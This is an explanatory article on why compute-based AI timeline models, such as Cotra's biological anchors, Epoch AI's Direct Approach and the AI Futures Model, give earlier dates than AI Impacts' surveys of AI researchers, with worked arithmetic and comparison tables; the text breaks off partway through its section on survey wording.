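# Why compute-based AI timeline models and surveys of AI researchers give different dates

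## The two kinds of forecast and the dates they give

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or exceed people at most kinds of work. Forecasters mainly use two methods. Some build compute models, estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system and then projecting when a developer will be able to afford it. Others survey researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, asking when they expect AI to reach that level or how likely they think it is by a given year.

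In 2023, the Direct Approach, a compute model from the research institute Epoch AI, gave a median date of about 2036. In October of that year, 2,778 AI researchers answered a survey, and their combined forecast was 2047 on one question and 2116 on a similar-sounding one. The survey's two dates are 69 years apart, and the earlier one is only about 11 years after the model's date.

Each of these years is a median, the year by which a forecast gives a 50% chance that developers have reached the milestone. A median alone doesn't show how widely a forecast spreads its probability. The 2023 survey forecast with a median of 2047, for example, also gives a 10% chance by 2027. For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against summarizing the survey with a single year. It proposes combining the questions about tasks and occupations and reporting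 two points, a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Most forecasts include a median, though, so it remains the easiest figure to compare.

### The survey of researchers

The survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Katja Grace, who heads the project, led all four waves, as she says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology. The main questions have stayed nearly identical, so the dates can be compared across years, which is true of few other expert forecasts.

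The pool of respondents has changed more. In summer 2022 AI Impacts wrote to authors from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 of them replied, about 17%. In 2023 it wrote to authors from six conferences and journals, and offered each participant $50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. Adding venues does not seem to have shifted the dates much, since authors from the four new ones held similar opinions to those from the original two.

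The published medians for the December 2024 wave come from a press report by Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian financial news site. According to the report, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a 10% response rate. After they removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the same total and describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents it lists for the year before.

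With response rates this low, the people who answered could differ from those who did not. In 2023 the organisers checked and found that most groups had replied at similar rates, but authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. According to Portfolio.hu, the survey's organisers think the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. That shortage may matter more for timelines than the uneven response rates do.

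AI Impacts asked its respondents about two milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves, defines both. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. The second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", which means that for any occupation someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Surgery would therefore count as automatable even if a hospital that could replace its surgeons with machines decided to keep the surgeons.

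| Wave | Respondents | HLMI median | FAOL median | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Later accounts, including the Portfolio.hu report, give 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 wave. Nothing below depends on that year.

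The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier over the next fourteen months. The forecast wait, counted from the time of each survey, fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in little more than a year.

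The last column of the table is odd. Occupations more or less consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to think of an occupation they could not do. Grace and colleagues also note that HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has already happened or is at least close. Yet in each of the first three waves, the FAOL date was more than sixty years after the HLMI date. They call this surprising and write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts". The 56-year gap in the 2024 wave is the smallest so far, but it is still longer than respondents expected to wait for HLMI.

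AI Impacts asked different people about HLMI and FAOL, so the 2040s date for machines mastering every task and the 2110s date for every job don't come from the same researchers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random within the same pool, so the two groups should have held roughly the same views about AI.

Respondents in the 2023 wave also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If progress continues at the same average speed, the median projection reaches human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the FAOL forecast of 93. This gives the HLMI date some support that the FAOL date lacks, but the extrapolation is crude and covers one area at a time, so it does not settle which question respondents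 understood better.

The dates in the table come from a single curve, which AI Impacts makes by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the results. The median respondent's answer can be quite different. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, the median respondent gave 100 years for an even chance of FAOL, which points to 2116, twenty years before the date from the averaged curve.

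### The compute models

Compute models rarely forecast dates for either of the survey's milestones, HLMI and FAOL. The early ones forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. The survey's milestones depend only on what machines could do, even if nobody put them to use.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) shaped much of the later discussion. It estimates how much computation training transformative AI might require, using biological reference points such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the total performed over the course of evolution. It then projects when cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets would make such training possible. Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts lists Cotra's median date for transformative AI as 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031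 and a 90% chance only after 2100.

Two years later Cotra moved her personal median to 2040. Epoch AI classifies this as a judgment-based forecast rather than a model-based one, although she derived it with the same model. Part of the twelve-year change reflects a lower bar for what would count as TAI rather than a new view of AI. The rest came from her greater confidence that developers could reach TAI by scaling up existing methods.

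Not all models give early dates. The same review covers Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model, which treats the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next one will succeed. The model uses growth in computation only as one way to count attempts. It gives a 20% chance of TAI by 2100, which puts its median after that date. The models that give early dates estimate what a system would need and then extrapolate trends to find when that need will be met.

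Like the date from Cotra's model, the date from Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) depends on the inputs. The Direct Approach is an interactive tool that lets users choose those inputs, so 2036 is best read as the result for one set of assumptions.

The newest dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Its model goes beyond the original question of when enough computation becomes affordable, and is also meant to capture how much AI speeds up AI research. Its milestones are different too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. It also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats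 top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

| Published | Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra, biological anchors | TAI | 2052 |
| 2022 | Cotra, personal revision | TAI, with a lower bar | 2040 |
| 2023 | Epoch AI, Direct Approach | TAI | about 2036 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | SAR | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project, all authors | SAR | 2027 |
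| November 2026 | AI Futures Project, all authors | TED-AI | around the end of 2027 |

The last three rows give medians inferred from stated probabilities. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

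One piece of evidence caused most of that last revision. On November 5 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance.

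They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of recent progress gave July or September 2027, and one that used staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The authors say they published in haste and may have made errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

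The report behind this debate is hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. One sceptic of rapid self-improvement complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but agreed that the debate needs much more concrete evidence, of better quality.

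The 2027 date is the least settled in the table for that reason. Even without the METR report, the model dates would still be earlier than the survey's. Before the report, Kokotajlo's median was already the end of 2028, more than a decade before the HLMI median, though his colleagues' dates at that time were all later than his.

### Forecasts of the same age

Every series in the two tables has moved over time, most of them towards earlier dates. Comparing a 2016 survey with a 2026 model would therefore mix the effect of the method with the effect of ten years of news, so it is better to compare forecasts made at about the same time.

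Cotra's original model is closest in time to the 2022 survey. Their medians, 2052 for TAI and 2060 for HLMI, are eight years apart, and the two forecasts stay close along most of their length. Epoch AI, which filled in some of the values with fitted curves, lists these probabilities:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, biological anchors (2020) | 8% | 47% | 78% |
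| ESPAI, HLMI question (2022) | 12% | 40% | 74% |

The surveyed researchers expected slightly faster near-term AI progress than the compute model predicted. As of 2022, the difference between the two forecasts was small enough to need little explanation.

By then, though, Cotra had revised her date to 2040, which is fairer to compare with that year's survey. It is 20 years before the HLMI date and 124 years before the FAOL date. Two groups of forecasters also gave dates closer to Cotra's than to the researchers', though neither ran a compute model to get them. In October 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2039 for artificial general intelligence, and Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in prediction contests, had 2043 for a machine that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test.

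The 2023 model and survey are the closest pair in time. The Direct Approach gave a date 11 years earlier than the survey's HLMI date and 80 years earlier than its FAOL date. Most of the gap between the model and the FAOL date comes from the difference between the survey's own two questions, which accounts for 69 of the 80 years in 2023 and 104 of the 124 years in 2022.

There is no well-matched pair of model and survey forecasts for 2026. The AI Futures Project's date for SAR is 15 years earlier than the latest HLMI median and 71 years earlier than the latest FAOL median, but the model output dates from November 2026 and the survey answers from December 2024. AI Impacts didn't publish the 2024 wave until September 2026, so the figures look more recent than they are. If the HLMI date had kept moving earlier at its most recent rate, five years in fourteen months, a survey in November 2026 would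 have given a date of about 2034, and the gap would be seven years. At the 2016 to 2022 rate, the date would scarcely have moved. Nobody can tell which rate is closer to the truth until AI Impacts runs another wave. The milestones also match poorly, since a company could prefer automated researchers to human ones long before machines can wire a house.

Four explanations could account for the gaps, and more than one may be right. The wording of the survey questions and the way the answers are combined may make the survey's dates later or widen the differences between them. The forecasts may be for different events, so a model and a survey could give dates decades apart and both be correct. Many of the researchers may never have weighed the arguments from computation, and would change their answers if they did. Or the two sides may know much the same facts but disagree about what those facts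 imply for the years ahead.

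## How a compute model arrives at a date

A compute model compares the computation needed to train a system with the computation a developer can afford. In a walk-through of Cotra's report, Epoch AI explains that if computation is a key bottleneck to AI progress, forecasters can work with something they can count, which is easier than asking directly when AI will transform the world.

### The arithmetic

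Forecasters count computation in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's retrospective on Cotra's model. Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a system that could transform the economy, so forecasters spread their probability over a range, often a very wide one.

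The supply side has three parts: how much money a developer will spend on a training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how far better algorithms have cut the FLOP needed for a given result. Their product is effective compute:

> effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms since the base year

Suppose that every year developers spend twice as much, a dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOP, and better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given result to a third. Effective compute then grows by 2 × 1.5 × 3, or ninefold, each year. If growth stays steady, the wait follows from one division:

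> years to wait = log₁₀(requirement ÷ present effective compute) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The top of the fraction counts the factors of ten still missing, and the bottom counts the factors of ten gained in a year. Take a developer who has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute today, and three guesses about what the milestone requires:

| Requirement | Factors of ten missing | Wait at tenfold growth | Wait at threefold growth |
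|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² FLOP | 5 | 5 years | 10.5 years |
| 10³³ FLOP | 6 | 6 years | 12.6 years |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 7 | 7 years | 14.7 years |

Raising the requirement tenfold delays the date by one year if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and by about two years if it grows threefold. A hundredfold error in the requirement therefore shifts the date by only two to four years. Errors in the growth rate can shift it more, since cutting growth from tenfold to threefold a year more than doubles every wait in the table.

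To get probabilities, the forecaster repeats the calculation across the whole range of requirements. Someone who thinks 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP are equally likely would, at tenfold annual growth, give a one-third chance of reaching the milestone within three years, two-thirds within six and certainty within nine. At threefold annual growth, certainty would take almost 19 years. The range of dates in a forecast therefore depends on both the growth rate and the forecaster's uncertainty about the requirement.

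*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a write-up from a forecasting tournament, describes the output of Cotra's model as the chance that the necessary computation will be obtainable by a given year. Reading that as a date for the AI itself requires assuming that somebody will then know how to train the system, which some critics doubt.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered six hypotheses about the requirement. She gave most weight to three that start from the human brain. Her central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed that a transformative system would need about ten times as much, partly because of how sophisticated the AI designs of 2020 seemed to her. To get from running such a system to training it, she used this formula:

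> training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the system performs in each second of its own experience. H is the horizon length, roughly how many of those seconds it has to act before it gets useful feedback. The last term is the number of such stretches it needs to learn from, which rises with P, the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). K and α come from studies of how much data neural networks of different sizes need.

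She settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴ for P, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain. She combined the computation that existing networks perform per parameter with a guess about how often each parameter would need to be used. She based that guess on how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and type, and how quickly they react. These are all measured quantities, but she chose to treat them as good guides to an artificial system, and her plausible range still ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters.

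Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. An AI that answers customer service calls might learn from feedback on each call, which lasts a few minutes, or even on each word. But some abilities that matter for transforming the economy may be ones that natural selection tuned over generations lasting many years, and training might have to reproduce something similar. She therefore considered everything from one second to several years plausible. Going from a one-second to a one-year horizon multiplies the compute requirement by about 32 million, the number of seconds in a year. This accounts for most of the spread in her brain-based estimates, whose medians run from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. A increase of seven factors of ten takes seven years at tenfold annual growth and almost 15 at threefold annual growth.

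The other three hypotheses use different reference points. The genome anchor assumes that the system has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs over a human life, and the evolution anchor uses all the computation that evolution performed on the way to the human brain. Astral Codex Ten puts the evolution figure at 10⁴⁵ FLOP and notes that it counts only nematode worms, because all other animals together would add a negligible amount. Epoch AI gives a range of 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP from the low end of the lifetime anchor to the high end of the evolution anchor.

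The anchors span 28 factors of ten, but the extremes affect the median very little because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days. The more exotic anchors mostly add probability to very early and very late dates.

On the supply side, she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to the retrospective, it had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at a constant rate and put the date in the early 2040s. Her median was 2052 because growth in the model does not stay constant. For example, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the lifetime anchor's compute requirement every 3.5 years but could never reduce it by more than a factor of about a hundred. The whole calculation gave the probabilities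 in the previous section, which rise from 8% by 2030 to 78% by 2100.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that these probabilities implied too much certainty. According to Astral Codex Ten, he pointed out that Cotra used a wide distribution for the requirement but single fixed values for important supply inputs, such as how fast the price of computation falls. Using distributions for those inputs too would have put more probability on very early dates. The arithmetic above supports his objection, since an error in the growth rate affects every year of the forecast.

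Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation where Cotra worked, considered her forecast the most informative one available for transformative AI. But he wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable.

### Scaling laws and feedback loops

The Direct Approach replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as developers add computation and data. The remaining error indicates how long a passage a very good judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's, and this length grows with training computation. The user chooses a length at which imitation would be good enough to replace human work, perhaps that of a scientific paper, and uses the scaling law to calculate the FLOP needed to reach it. Epoch AI treats the result as closer to an upper limit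 than a best guess, because a system might do a scientist's work without being able to imitate a scientist perfectly.

This approach has the advantage of using data on the kind of system developers actually build. However, the modeler must still choose the length of the passage, which plays much the same role as the horizon length in Cotra's model.

Neither model lets AI affect when it arrives, but Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025) do. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains how both work. They set the requirement as Cotra does, then divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The forecaster estimates how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate the first 20%. Between those two points, AI does a growing share of the research.

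The extra research makes software more efficient, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. More efficient software raises effective compute, which automates more research tasks, and the cycle repeats. In GATE, investors also put more money into chips and training as AI raises economic output.

Suppose that effective compute must still grow by six factors of ten and that it grows tenfold a year. Without feedback from AI automating research, the wait is six years. If automation doubles the speed of progress halfway through, the last three factors take a year and a half, and the wait falls to four and a half years. The feedback only saves time once AI can do a useful share of the research, so it shortens the last part of the wait more than the first.

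Davidson's own settings gave a date of 2040 according to AI Futures Project, or 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten. Astral Codex Ten puts the starting date at 2053, before adding the feedback from AI speeding up AI research, so that feedback made the date about a decade earlier on either figure. GATE's median settings give 2034. Later forecasters who put newer growth figures into Davidson's model got dates around 2030, so growth rates alone can move the date from this kind of model by another decade.

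### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its current model in December 2025. It argued that trends in AI capabilities now provide better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company.

The model starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of coding task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. The modelers extrapolate the trend in time horizons, guess what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and work out how much effective compute that coder would need. They then project the growth of computation and research staff, allowing for slowdowns if money, chips or electricity run short and for the speed-up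 from AI that already does some of the coding. Running the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs gives a range of dates.

The second stage goes from the automated coder to SAR. Its main input is research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the coding, progress depends mostly on how fast its taste improves and how much computation the company has for experiments.

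This model is less clearly a "compute model" than Cotra's. AI Futures Project notes that in most of the simulations, better software accounts for more of the progress towards human-level AI than larger training runs do. The model still uses effective compute to connect its parts.

The team acknowledged that the task-length step is uncertain. Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know whether an automated coder would need to handle month-long tasks at 80% reliability or tasks that would take a person a century. He also did not know what shape the trend would take. He preferred a curve on which each doubling of task length is easier than the last, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. When he used a plain exponential and changed nothing else, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. An exponential with the faster doubling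 time of recent years, about four months, gave 2030. Whether the measurements carry over to real work is also disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI can do inside companies grows much more slowly.

Changes to the model itself have mattered as much as new data. The model that the same team used for *AI 2027* in April 2025 gave January 2027 for a slightly more demanding coding milestone, with Eli Lifland's median settings. The December model gave December 2031, almost five years later. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from automation before the milestone. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that made early automation look too powerful. Slower projected growth in computation and staff added about a year, counting the computation needed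 for experiments added another, and new estimates for other inputs added the last. Most of the shift came from the forecasters' further reasoning, and only part of that last year came from disappointing data.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to set the requirement for an automated coder, using coding uplift and revenue. The group explains that it was unclear what time horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to this milestone.

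Coding uplift is how much faster software engineers work because of AI. For the simplest version of the method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

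The weak point is the first number. A METR study had measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the low end of METR's range gives a date of spring 2030 for an automated coder, and the staff survey gives autumn 2027. The method doesn't require deciding what task length is enough, but its date depends on how much one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity.

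The revenue method uses the income of the leading AI developer. AI Futures Project found that this income had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. The team extends that relationship and guesses how much a company would earn by the time it had an automated coder. Each of the three forecasters then decides how much weight to give task lengths, uplift and revenue.

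Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and took this as a reason for more confidence. The methods are less independent than they look, because he chose the inputs for all of them and they share the same projections of future growth. Their agreement at least suggests that the date did not come from one odd feature of the task-length data.

### The November 2026 update

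For the November update, Lifland and colleagues kept this model but now used METR's estimate of AI's effect on progress at Anthropic to select among the model's simulated futures. They also compared the result with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
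| Software uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI self-improvement | some time in 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

The February date is the earliest because the runs that match METR's figure usually start with AI that already has the taste of a median researcher, and because in them automation speeds up progress further. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in half a year is slower than in most of the runs that matched only METR's figure. The straight-line method leaves out this further speed-up from automation and still gives a date in 2027.

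The update moved Lifland's median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027, according to a quotation from him in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The methods agree, but most of them rely on the same fact, that progress at Anthropic had recently become much faster. If that speed-up is temporary or smaller than METR thinks, the dates in several rows of the table all move later. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why their model had been so far off, so it is hard to know how much to trust it after the correction.

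In August, the team decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, with nobody deliberately slowing it. Its members had not been consistent about this before. The 2027 date is therefore a forecast of how fast companies could go. A pause by governments or the companies would delay the actual date without showing that the forecast was wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, accepts the direction of the change but gives SAR in 2027 somewhat less than a 50% chance. He thinks many people failed to take earlier evidence seriously and are now overreacting to the report. He and the team use the same report and the same milestone, so his estimate is lower because he judges differently how far to extend a recent trend.

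### Measured inputs and judged inputs

Some inputs to these models are measurements, such as past spending on training, chip prices and test results. Others are a forecaster's opinions, entered as numbers.

| Model | Mostly measured | Mostly judged |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | past prices of computation; data needs of neural networks; past gains in efficiency | weight on each anchor; horizon length; future spending and algorithmic progress |
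| Direct Approach | scaling laws for language models | how long a passage has to pass for human; future growth |
| Davidson's model and GATE | past growth in computation and efficiency | requirement for full automation; gap between 20% and 100% automation |
| AI Futures Model | task lengths; company revenue; ECI scores | level at which AI replaces coders; shape of the trends; improvement in research taste |

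Some inputs belong partly in both columns, because forecasters often start from a measurement and adjust it. For example, Cotra's main source for her estimate of algorithmic progress compared six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same performance, so the requirement halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a transformative system that nobody has built yet. Astral Codex Ten gives her adjusted figure as about 30% a year and quotes her comment that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

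With a constant growth rate and the twelve missing factors of ten, as before, her 30% gives a wait of about 22 years, the unadjusted 68% gives 18, and a later Epoch AI estimate that algorithms improve about threefold each year gives 13. Her adjustment therefore added about four years, and relying on image recognition, where progress was slower than in the most advanced systems, added about five more.

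Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent most of her time on the distribution of compute requirements and relatively little on price, algorithms and spending. Given the arithmetic of these models, those three growth inputs deserved more of her time.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The team tried not to look at the resulting dates while choosing their numbers in August 2026, so that they would not steer the model towards what they already believed. Lifland made one exception, checking the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift inputs. Even the 1.7-fold speed-up, which serves as data in the November update, is partly opinion, because it depends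 on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Forecasters use their own judgment again after the model has run, when they decide whether to adjust its output. In December 2025 Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he published mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. Kokotajlo intuitively expected an earlier date than the model gave that month, but he mostly deferred to the model and kept its median. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model's output of 70% by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035 was too confident, and he reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

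Compute models and surveys both depend heavily on expert opinion. A survey collects overall answers from many researchers, who don't have to explain them. A compute model uses the judgment of one to three people, who divide the question into parts and publish a number for each. One person's mistake about a growth rate can therefore move the model's date by several years, with no other answers to average it out. But a critic can find that number, replace it and see how the date changes, as later forecasters did with Davidson's model.

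## First explanation: the wording and arithmetic of the survey

AI Impacts arrived at 2047 and 2116 by asking each researcher for a few numbers and turning them into a curve, and both steps affect the dates. In 2023, answers to one version of the HLMI question gave an even chance by about 2040, four years after the date from Epoch AI's Direct Approach. If that version came closest to what the researchers thought, the survey's design produced most of their apparent disagreement with the compute model.

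### Two questions about nearly the same event

Because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the HLMI or FAOL question, the 69-year gap between the two dates must come from the questions or their context.

Going by the definitions, the date for FAOL should be the same or earlier. FAOL is, if anything, easier to reach, since it requires only that someone could build the machines.

People who got the HLMI question had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and people who got the FAOL question did not. The FAOL group also answered more questions beforehand. They first gave dates for automating four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Then they named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that as well.

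Grace and colleagues mention both differences as possible causes but report no test that would separate their effects. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers are still unsure after the 2024 wave why the gap is so large, and think the definitions and the way the questions are asked may explain part of it.

The survey's numbers offer a rough check on the assumption about science. Suppose the FAOL group held the same views as the HLMI group, but also allowed for a disaster that would permanently end AI progress. Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts shows the averaged HLMI curve reaching 80% in 2110. A 37.5% chance of permanent disaster would reduce that 80% to 50% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), moving the median to 2110, close to the FAOL date. A smaller chance would move the median less, and a temporary disaster would mostly delay it by however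 long the disaster lasted. The assumption could therefore explain most of the gap only if respondents were very pessimistic about the future of science.

The name of the milestone may matter more. "Full automation of labor" sounds as if machines have taken all the jobs, and respondents can easily forget the instruction to think about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of timeline forecasts, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a reading that AI Impacts tried to rule out. If specialists can read the milestone that way, some respondents probably did too, since the median respondent took only about 16 minutes to complete the whole survey.

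If an AI researcher's job consists of tasks, the survey's forecasts for that job and for HLMI cannot both be right. The 2023 chart of milestones by Grace and colleagues, which runs from earliest to latest, places "AI researcher" after HLMI, surgeon, and solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. VentureBeat gives the forecast for the mathematical problem as 27 years, or 2050. Taken together, the forecasts imply that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but will not do the job of an AI researcher until after 2050.

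The same chart shows another version of this puzzle. One of the survey's 39 narrower tasks was to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, carry out the study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, all without human help. Respondents expected this before HLMI, and before the 22 years that VentureBeat reports for proving publishable theorems. The forecast for automating AI research is therefore before 2045 when the question describes a task and after 2050 when it names an occupation. The task and the occupation do differ, because a researcher also chooses questions and supervises students, and a paper that barely gets into a conference need not be better than a person's. Still, anyone who compared the two answers would probably want to change at least one. No respondent had to reconcile them, because different people answered the questions on HLMI and on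 occupations.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the gap the strangest part of the results. He asked whether respondents really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations" while the AI does AI research. The compute models that include feedback from automated research assume instead that progress speeds up once AI can do AI research.

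### Thinking one occupation at a time

The questions that come before the FAOL question may lead respondents to give later dates. Someone who has just considered truck drivers, surgeons and the last job to be automated will probably treat "all occupations" as a list and estimate when the slowest one will be automated. Someone asked about "every task" without those earlier questions may picture a single event, the arrival of a very capable machine.

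A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Take ten occupations, each with a median wait of 20 years, and suppose that they fall independently. Suppose also that the waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of automation in the coming year stays the same for as long as it hasn't happened. The chance that one given occupation has fallen within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/20), and the chance that all ten have fallen is

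> (1 − 2^(−t/20))¹⁰

The probability that all ten occupations have been automated reaches 50% at about 78 years. It takes that long because at least one of the ten is very likely to be slow, even though nobody in the example expects any particular occupation to take 78 years. The median is 35 years with two occupations, 59 with five, and 98 with twenty.

Real occupations would not be automated independently, because one advance in AI could automate many of them together. If all ten were automated in the same year, the median would be 20 years again. If they were equally likely to be automated together or independently, the median would be about 52 years. The more general a person expects AI to be, the less the list should affect their estimate.

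The ratio in the example is close to the real one. In 2023 the combined forecasts were 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL, and ten independent occupations with a median of 24 years each would give 94. That agreement is luck, since ten was chosen only for convenience. Comparing the 10% and 90% points as well is a better check. In one version of the survey, respondents gave the number of years until each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The table compares the example with their median answers, as listed by Adamczewski.

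| Chance of having happened | HLMI, median answer | FAOL, median answer | One occupation in the example | Last of ten in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 40 years | 3 years | 46 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 70 years | 20 years | 78 years |
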